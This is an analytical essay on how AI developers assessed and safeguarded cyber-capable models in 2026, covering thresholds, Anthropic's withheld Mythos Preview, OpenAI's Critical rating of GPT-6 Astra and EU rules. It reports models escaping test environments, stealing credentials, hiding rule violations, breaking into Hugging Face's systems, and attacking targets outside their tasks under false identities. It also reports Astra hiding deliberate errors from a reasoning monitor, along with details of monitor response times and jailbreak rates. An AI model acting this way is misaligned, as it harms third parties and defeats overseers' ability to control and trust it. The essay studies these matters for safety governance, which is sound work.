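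OpenAI took broadly similar measures for GPT-5.3-Codex in the same month, on broadly similar evidence. OpenAI's framework required adequate safeguards before release, and the company published how often its monitor missed dangerous messages. But Anthropic's cyber assessment gives no detection rates for the new probes, and Anthropic wrote only that it "may" use blocking. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the safeguards would have hindered a skilled attacker when Opus 4.6 was released.

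### Claude Mythos Preview is withheld from the public

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it publicly. No major developer had held back a model as too dangerous since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes the decision to a "large increase in capabilities". In a summary of the card in *Overview*, hugobowne writes that cyber capabilities drove the decision and that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it.

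| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, single attempts | 93% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 66% | 83% |
| Exploits for the Firefox 147 browser | 15.2% | 84% |
| UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack | Never completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

Cybench is almost useless for measuring the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. According to hugobowne, in *Section 3*, Anthropic even gives Opus 4.6 a perfect score in the Mythos Preview card, apparently because it used a slightly different set of challenges or different settings. CyberGym is more useful, since Mythos Preview failed half as often as Opus 4.6 on it.

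Anthropic's own Firefox benchmark shows the largest difference. It measures whether a model can develop working exploits for the browser, and Mythos Preview succeeded more than five times as often as a model only two months older. It reached full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program, 72.4% of the time. Many CTFs leave out hardened, widely used software such as browsers.

Anthropic gave access to a limited set of partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. The programme is meant to let organisations responsible for important software find and fix flaws before attackers have a model that can find them too. Anthropic later announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

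Partners got the model with few restrictions. Classifiers check their exchanges for misuse, but according to hugobowne they do not block anything, because Anthropic trusts these users. For later models on general release, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk requests that could serve attack or defence. Anthropic thus relied mainly on choosing who got access, whereas OpenAI had made GPT-5.3-Codex available to anyone with an account and relied on monitoring.

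The choice spares defenders the false alarms that OpenAI's monitor produced. But it gets riskier as the programme grows, because each new organisation adds employees who might misuse the model and accounts that someone might steal. Vetting users also doesn't prevent the model itself from misbehaving. According to hugobowne, earlier versions of Mythos Preview had escaped from their test environments, stolen credentials and covered up rule violations.

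Withholding the model went further than OpenAI's framework would have required for a model designated High, which can be generally released with sufficient safeguards. Five days before the announcement, perhaps by coincidence, Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1 of its own policy that it remained free to take measures such as pausing development even when the policy did not call for them.

Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delay development and release as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors with a "highly capable" model and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic currently decides whether a model is highly capable by how much it could speed up AI research, so a lead in hacking alone does not trigger the commitment.

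### What the 32-step attack measures

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran the model on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from the first scouting to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours.

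Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. If that average includes the three full runs, the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps. Partial results like this are useful for judging uplift, but Google did not publish them for Gemini 3 Pro.

In a chain this long, a small improvement in the success rate at each step has a large effect on thechance of completing the attack. As a simplification, suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attack. A model that completes the chain 30% of the time then succeeds at each step about 96.3% of the time. To complete it 60% of the time, the model needs to succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time.

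In May a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that this checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, and that Anthropic had rolled it out to its partners. Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement well, because two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

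However, independent evidence suggests that the improvement was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the much stronger April version that Glasswing participants received. The early checkpoint was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. AISI's first result was probably for that weaker version. If so, the 3 of 10 understated what partners could do with the model. Many of the benchmarks used for comparison were also nearly saturated, so they hid the difference.

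AISI's range still leaves out much of what makes real networks hard to attack. It has fewer machines, services and files than a typical company network, so the model has less to search. More importantly, like OpenAI's range, it has no defenders, so the model faced no penalty for its seven unfinished attempts in April.

Quinn reports in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. This is a serious gap when comparing the result with OpenAI's definition of High, part of which concerns reasonably hardened targets.

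### Mythos, Fable and Claude Opus 5

Anthropic soon made restricted access a standing arrangement. In June 2026 it published a joint system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded of the two. This fits its April plan to block more for the general public than for vetted defenders, and resembles OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Opus 5, released in July. The model is comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many evaluations. But according to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, it is weaker at offensive cyber work, partly because Anthropic avoided training it on relevant material.

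This approach tries to keep the ability from developing, whereas filters and vetting control who can use it. If it works, attackers gain less from a jailbreak, but defenders outside an access programme also lose some help. It also brings back the inability argument, which Anthropic said in February its saturated tests could no longer support. To rely on that argument, the company needs tests hard enough for Opus 5 to fail and some assurance that the model's general programming skill does not make up for the missing training.

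### The case for discretion and the case against it

Mythos Preview is the best example in favour of discretion. Under OpenAI's thresholds, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview might both have counted as High and required the same safeguards, although Mythos Preview was more than five times as good at exploiting a browser. Anthropic could respond to that difference, and to the chance to give defenders a head start, without first deciding which definition the model met.

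Discretion also works better when tests are no longer informative. Google's alert threshold had stopped distinguishing between its models, whereas Anthropic could set aside its saturated scores and act on actual attacks and its testers' impressions.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check such a decision. The company's policy had no rules about cyber, so Anthropic would not have broken any if it had instead put Mythos Preview on general sale with the same safeguards as Opus 4.6. Employees can report suspected violations, and an outside reviewer examines about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but that review excludes "substantive outcomes".

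Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was too cautious, either. Scientific American reported that security experts agreed Mythos Preview's capabilities mattered, but some did not accept the most alarming claims about it. A company also gains attention by calling its product too dangerous to sell. If Anthropic had published a threshold, sceptics could have tested the claim against it.

A defender of Anthropic might answer that thresholds constrain companies less than they seem to. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, including its key commitments. Google redefined its cyber threshold and OpenAI reinterpreted its rule on internal safeguards, which supports this argument. Still, critics can compare the old and new texts when a company changes a rule, as the Midas Project did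 with OpenAI's, whereas a company with no rule may leave no record of a decision to do nothing.

Good decisions so far are also limited evidence that later ones will be good. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release that model but that its process for judging dangerous capabilities "is breaking down" and could not be relied on to get the next major model right. His concern was wider than cyber, but it applies especially there because decisions are left to the judgement of people whose company may be under heavy pressure to release.

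However, a company can set a threshold and still keep the benefits of discretion. It can commit to minimum safeguards at a stated level and remain free to do more, as Anthropic's policy already does for biological weapons. Under a cyber threshold, Anthropic could still have withheld Mythos Preview, and would have been restricted only from doing less than the minimum.

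## GPT-6 Astra moves from uncertain to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September it concluded that the model had reached Critical, OpenAI's most severe threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had treated models as High out of precaution since February, but it never clearly concluded that one had reached that threshold.

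### High from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI kept applying High safeguards to its leading models after GPT-5.3-Codex, including GPT-5.4 Thinking in March. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, was rated High but below Critical, according to *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber and Expands TAC Program* (2026). In July, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including the flagship, Sol.

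OpenAI's wording became firmer in August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it described earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". A few days later, it said that Sol "was assessed as High", according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

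OpenAI made these statements to explain that the models were below Critical. Although the statements sound like a positive finding, OpenAI offered no new argument that Sol met the definition of High. On 22 September, it went back to "treating" when it classified two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI seems to have gradually stopped using "cannot rule out" High without formally replacing it.

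OpenAI could probably have made the case that the High threshold had been met. A model can reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. By August, OpenAI researchers had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could combine to break out of the browser's protective sandbox. But the researchers took part in that work, so it was not fully automated, and a more certain classification would not have changed the safeguards.

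OpenAI decided that Sol had not reached Critical, because it could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not, in tests, carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. This applied the inability argument one threshold higher. Four weeks after the July card, OpenAI could no longer make that argument for its newest model.

### Doubt and pauses in August

OpenAI evaluated Astra over a few days in early August and found large advances in programming and cybersecurity. On the evening of 6 August, the company decided that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it said so publicly the next day, well before release.

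Once a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access, encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. I think this partial pause is a fair reading of the rule, which requires specified safeguards rather than a fixed period of inactivity. Strictly, the rule did not apply yet, because OpenAI was still unsure whether Astra had reached Critical.

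A separate pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that many other workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

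That was four days before OpenAI named Astra Critical, so the designation itself did not start a new halt. By then OpenAI had already built many of the safeguards that a Critical designation calls for, which is the purpose of taking precautions before the evidence is certain. But OpenAI announced the Critical finding in the same post in which it judged its safeguards good enough for release. A company that controls when its assessment ends could delay a Critical finding until it is ready to sell the model. I know of no evidence that OpenAI did so, and its public warning on 7 August makes it less likely.

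### From benchmarks to a real browser

The Astra assessment used almost none of the tests behind the February decision. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them. Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on all of the harder replacements, but the margins varied widely.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
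|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in large JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench, up to 4 attempts | Work out what a program does without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
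| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Complete a long attack with several stages | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last row shows how fast the older evidence expired. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios in February.

ExploitBench shows another weakness of benchmarks. It contains 41 known V8 vulnerabilities, and Astra got a perfect score even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspects that the model had memorized some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that to attack V8 instead.

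OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's highest success rate on it was 31.5%, against 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol. The drop from 100% exaggerates the effect of memory, because ExploitBench counts the best of five attempts and gives credit for partial progress. During this second test, Astra found two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. This is direct evidence that it can develop zero-day exploits, an ability the definition of Critical requires.

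The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own experts, who tested Astra on real, widely used software in a laboratory. They gave it a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. This limit matters because human guidance had made it hard to tell how much the models had contributed to earlier discoveries that developers credited to them.

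Astra needed 29 hours to find several unknown flaws in a browser and build an attack that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release that people use. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control in less than 12 hours.

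OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the designation as a conclusion from all the evidence and does not name a deciding result. Expert assessments had also contributed to the doubt on 7 August. Still, these two experiments are the strongest evidence for a positive finding. A model that breaks into a current browser by itself has shown the ability, even if it fails elsewhere, whereas passing a CTF leaves the question open.

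However, the definition requires a Critical model to find and develop exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI describes only two in detail. It says the targets included these two but doesn't give the total, so the success rate is unknown. Irregular used Astra to find zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, which supports the claim of breadth. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

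The disagreement may result from different definitions of "hardened" or from differences in how long each tester let the model work. If Irregular's standard is right, Astra came close to Critical without clearly meeting the definition. OpenAI's verdict is still reasonable, because waiting to confirm the full "many" systems would mean waiting for the danger that the threshold is supposed to anticipate.

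### Safeguards during development

A High rating mainly requires OpenAI to protect the model's weights and prevent misuse before release. A Critical rating requires safeguards that work while the company is still building the model. OpenAI now had to guard throughout against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody asked for.

OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, before OpenAI staff could use the model as a coding agent. After Astra passed, OpenAI still restricted its use at first. The company also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. In August it acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered most dangerous and had missed other training and inference with tools.

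Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. That is much less than the 12 hours Astra needed for its operating-system exploit, but long enough for an agent to use an exploit it already has. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

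OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra. The system reads the model's reasoning and actions while the model works, and can pause or end a task. It runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it reacts. It also cannot automatically pause some requests from software developers.

Astra also weakens this safeguard. It hid wrongdoing much better than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI told it to, at least in its written reasoning. On one set of questions about dangerous knowledge, both models lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9% when asked. When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

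OpenAI admits that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming. In its capability tests, it has not found Astra doing this without instructions. The Critical finding holds either way, since a model cannot fake a working exploit. But the inability argument depends on models showing their full ability, so the difficulty of detecting underperformance is a serious problem for any later verdict that a model like Astra is below a threshold.

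### The public version and the testers' version

OpenAI released Astra widely on 3 September but limited its advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Members of Daybreak Blue were to receive them next. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) had earlier introduced Daybreak Blue as one of OpenAI's two access tiers for approved defenders.

The public version supports defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI measured the difference by counting how often each version completed a task:

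| Type of work | Astra for the public | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The gap comes from safeguards rather than a difference in skill. OpenAI notes that its published Astra results for the newer V8 vulnerabilities come from tests with Daybreak Blue access, so they do not show what an ordinary customer can get. Daybreak Blue also limits what Astra will do, and even with that access Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

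OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals for the public version. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak of this kind had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten different ones would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time. The attacker would then have to evade the separate monitors, which OpenAI says perform comparably to GPT-5.5's.

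Four outside companies tested the whole system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures. This is better evidence than OpenAI had in February, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed about ten hours to find a universal jailbreak. The evidence does not show how well Astra would resist a patient attacker with a method the testers had not thought of.

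OpenAI warned that the stricter safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### The Hugging Face intrusion and thresholds for misuse

Astra played no part in the July intrusion. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company was testing other models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to attack.

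None of the models involved had a Critical rating, because Astra was the first to receive one. OpenAI's safeguards for High models were mostly meant to stop customers from misusing them, but no malicious customer was involved in this attack. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that its production safeguards would have prevented it. If so, the company had suitable protections but had not applied them where it was deliberately drawing out the models' most dangerous abilities.

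This shows that tying safeguards to a test result is circular. Testers must run a model with few restrictions to learn whether it has reached a threshold, but if it has, the test may be dangerous. The company therefore has to take precautions for testing before it knows the result. An alert threshold could help, because if one model reached it, the company would know to secure its tests of the next.

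OpenAI's disputed rule on internal use already covered a High model's own misbehaviour, so its framework had not ignored the problem. The intrusion also fell far short of the severe harm that the framework is meant to prevent. Better isolation might have stopped the attack whatever the models' ratings.

Capability alone was a poor guide to the risk. A model that was harmless in a sealed environment could be dangerous in a poorly sealed one, and a less capable model that exceeds its limits may do more damage than a stronger one that stays within them. OpenAI accepted part of this criticism when it wrote on 18 August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

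### Two tests of unrequested attacks

After the intrusion, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, ExploitGym, to build a test with a decoy, a vulnerable system outside the assignment that a model could attack to obtain the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, attacked the decoy in 56% of runs, while Astra never attacked it.

AISI found that Astra, in some runs of simulated cyber tests, attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to. The simulated tests were difficult, earlier attempts at them had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response, so Astra could not reach a real system.

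In these attacks, the model tried to slip malicious code into open-source software. Sometimes it invented false identities or first made honest contributions to win the developers' trust. According to OpenAI's system card, it attempted such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

A clearer instruction prevented nearly all of the attacks. This remedy is simple, but it relies on the people who write the instructions to foresee what a model might try. Astra often considered the limits of its task and then crossed them. It also often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

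Astra never attacked OpenAI's decoy, but it attacked other targets in AISI's simulations. This may be because OpenAI's improvements in training carried over well to its own decoy and less well to a new situation. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

Neither test establishes how Astra would behave in a real network, because the model often suspects that it is in a test. AISI points out that if Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger. But models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking out-of-scope targets, so a model may be careless with real systems that it mistakes for simulated ones.

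### Later classifications and stricter training

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna below Critical on 22 September. For GPT-6 Sol, it argued partly that the model performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores support this, as GPT-6 Sol broke only one of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, the same number as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's new ability to hide its reasoning is less of a concern with GPT-6 Sol, which has much less control over its written reasoning than Astra does.

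On 5 November OpenAI gave its second Critical rating, to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to help develop exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. It offered the model only to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for work such as penetration testing.

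These large numbers come from two systems and from work with researchers, so they are weaker evidence than they seem of success against "many" systems "without human intervention". Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that Irregular again saw no success against fully hardened targets. On Irregular's FrontierCyber test, GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges, slightly fewer than Astra's 96, and none of the 15 hardest.

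In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for a second time after further incidents with its agents. It resumed in October with stronger protection and with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. The second pause came only weeks after OpenAI had judged its strengthened safeguards sufficient for Astra's release, which suggests that the controls on its own research were still weaker than those on its product.

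On 18 November OpenAI set out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so the outcome also depends on how quickly the monitors and staff notice any danger that does not trigger the automatic stop.

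## Common rules for uncertain cyber results

When cyber results were ambiguous, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, Google cleared Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic decided case by case. Each developer could err by guarding a harmless model, which inconveniences users unnecessarily, or by leaving a dangerous one unguarded, which may help attackers. The amount of evidence needed to justify safeguards depends on how often the tests are wrong and how harmful each kind of error is.

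### Weighing false alarms against missed ones

In a hypothetical example, developers test 100 models, 10 of which are truly above a capability threshold. The test flags 9 of those 10, but also 18 of the 90 below the threshold. Only 9 of the 27 flagged models are therefore above the threshold, and the test misses one model that is.

Suppose also that leaving a dangerous model unguarded is 20 times as bad as guarding a harmless one. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, the expected loss is 20p without safeguards and 1 − p with them. Safeguards are worthwhile when 20p is greater than 1 − p, so when p is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. A flagged model has a 33% chance of being dangerous and an unflagged one has a 1.4% chance, so the developer should guard only the flagged models, although two-thirds of them are harmless.

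The table shows the total cost of three policies for different cost ratios, counting the cost of guarding one harmless model as 1.

| Policy | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard no models | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Guard flagged models only | 19 | 38 | 118 |
| Guard all models | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Guarding only the flagged models is the best choice for any ratio between 2 and 72. Nobody can calculate the true ratio exactly, but a developer with a reasonably good test only needs to know that it lies in this wide range.

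The ratio also depends on the safeguard. If halting development costs ten times as much as monitoring users, the ratio for the same harm falls from 20 to 2, and the break-even probability rises to 1 in 3. A flag is then barely enough to justify a halt. A developer can therefore reasonably start monitoring on much weaker evidence than it needs to stop work. Safeguards that prevent only part of the harm also need stronger evidence. If monitoring prevents half the harm, it is worthwhile only when the probability is above 1 in 11.

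Now suppose the test saturates and all 100 models pass it. A pass no longer gives any information, so each model's probability of being dangerous is 10%, the share of dangerous models in the whole group. That is still above 1 in 21, so the developer should guard every model. The total loss is then 90 instead of 38, and it falls on users of the harmless models.

If only 2 of the 100 models were dangerous, each model would still have a 2% chance of being dangerous after the same saturated test, and the developer should guard none of them. But tests usually saturate because models have improved, and improved models are more likely to be dangerous. A developer that kept using the old share of dangerous models would underestimate the risk.

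Nobody has checked 100 real models against the harm they could do, so the example cannot settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex deserved its designation.

### What the AI companies agree on

The closest thing to a common industry position is the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published eight days after GPT-5.3-Codex. The Forum based the report on discussions among its members, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

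The Forum advises developers to combine several tests with other evidence, because a single result will rarely show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests checking whether a model is significantly better than existing tools at five tasks: planning attacks, finding new zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, gaining more privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target by itself. For the first four, helping a person do the task also counts. Testing for such help would fill a gap in OpenAI's three tests and Google's simulated attacks, in which the model works alone.

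Companies' cyber thresholds differ more than the Forum suggests when it describes most of them as variations on two ideas: substantial help for people with little expertise, and fully autonomous attacks. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker, Microsoft has four levels of risk, and Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. The Forum also lists Anthropic's entry on cyber operations as a threshold, although Anthropic had never settled what the threshold was and dropped the entry 11 days later.

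The Forum concedes that words such as "significant" and "material" leave developers to judge how much uplift is too much, and that companies have not agreed on what counts as good security for a target. It also points out that the frameworks contain little about highly skilled attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. OpenAI, however, designed its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex against that group.

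The Frontier Model Forum does not specify how much evidence a developer needs to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, or how test scores translate into risk. A company could follow all of the Forum's recommendations and still decide either way on whether a borderline model like GPT-5.3-Codex needs extra safeguards.

### Safety margins in the EU code

The European Union puts the burden of proof on the developer. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, including the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. For each risk, they define measurable capability tiers and explain how they will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may develop or sell a model only if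 they find the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin.

The margin has to allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out its full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. Developers must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. Google's safety buffer, the gap between its alert threshold and the CCL, mainly covers later improvements.

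The code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not specify its size. In the example above, a developer could widen its margin by lowering the test's pass mark until the test flags all 10 dangerous models, along with 45 of the 90 harmless ones. The total loss would be 45 at any ratio, compared with 38 for the old mark at a ratio of 20. The wider margin is worthwhile only if the ratio is above 27, so a developer cannot justify a margin without some estimate of the harm it is trying to prevent.

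Signatories must also act before a model's risk becomes unacceptable if they can foresee that it soon will. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. This serves the same purpose as Google's alert threshold but requires an explicit forecast, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

Under the code, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report before releasing a model, with its test results and a detailed justification of its verdict, including the margins. If Google follows the code, the AI Office may know how large a margin Google allowed for Gemini 3 Pro, though the public does not.

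Some of the developers' published cyber rules seem inconsistent with the code. The code requires each set of tiers to include at least one that the model has not reached, but GPT-6 Astra has reached Critical, OpenAI's highest. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Both companies may have defined further tiers in documents for the AI Office. If they have not, their rules do not meet the code.

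A developer can skip parts of the assessment for a model that is similar to one it has already found safe. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must again leave a margin for measurement error. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro in this way because Flash is less capable. The same argument would be harder to make for Gemini 3.6 Flash, because it far outscored its reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on long programming tasks.

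### What is binding and what is advice

The binding law is the EU's AI Act. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission's powers to enforce them, for example by recalling a model, were to begin a year later. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex before enforcement was due to begin and Astra a month after that date.

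The code is voluntary, and a developer may show by other means that it complies with the Act. For signatories, the European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the code. Adhering to the code reduces paperwork but does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Commission's list as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering.

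The margins' practical effect depends on whether the AI Office can check them. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also worried that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments.

The Forum's report is only advice, as is a template by METR (2025) that turns the code into a model framework and includes "appropriate safety margins". The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks. This might have helped with the Hugging Face attack, where the models' behaviour mattered as much as their skill. Companies choose what to put in their own frameworks, but California's SB 53 requires major developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

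### How outsiders assess the developers' verdicts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the safety tests of eight AI companies in November 2025. It found no mention of cyber tests for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. xAI had tested Grok 4's hacking skills but had not classified the results. The institute recorded a result against a formal cyber threshold only for Google.

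The comparison describes OpenAI as merely tracking GPT-5's cyber capabilities, although OpenAI's framework already had High and Critical thresholds. It records which tests companies ran but does not assess how well they drew conclusions from the results. Still, it is a useful warning against reading a High designation as a ranking, because a model with no reported cyber tests could be just as dangerous as one that its developer treats as High.

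*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines whether an outsider can use eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to reconstruct the reasoning from a test result, through the threshold and safeguards, to the decision to release. Samadi finds the documents weakest where they give a polished conclusion without the decision rule or test conditions behind it.

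Samadi praises how Anthropic assessed the risk of Claude Opus 4 helping with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic described one range of results that would rule the danger out, another that would establish it, and a middle range in which it applied stronger protections because it could not tell whether the danger was present. Samadi also likes Meta's report on its model Muse Spark, which separates the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains after them.

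Samadi's study leaves out GPT-5.3-Codex, the clearest example of this reasoning in cyber. By his standard, OpenAI's card for that model does fairly well on logic but badly on the decision rule, because OpenAI's written account gives none of the pass marks. Samadi considers Google's full report on Gemini 3 Pro a more serious case than its short model card, but Google also withheld the score that triggers its alert. Studying documents can reveal gaps like these but not whether a verdict was correct.

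The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also reviewed Google's Gemini 3 documents. A commenter complained that Google had not named its outside testers, and suggested that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day, even if their full reports took longer. That seems a modest request, given that OpenAI named Irregular and the US government's testing centre in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

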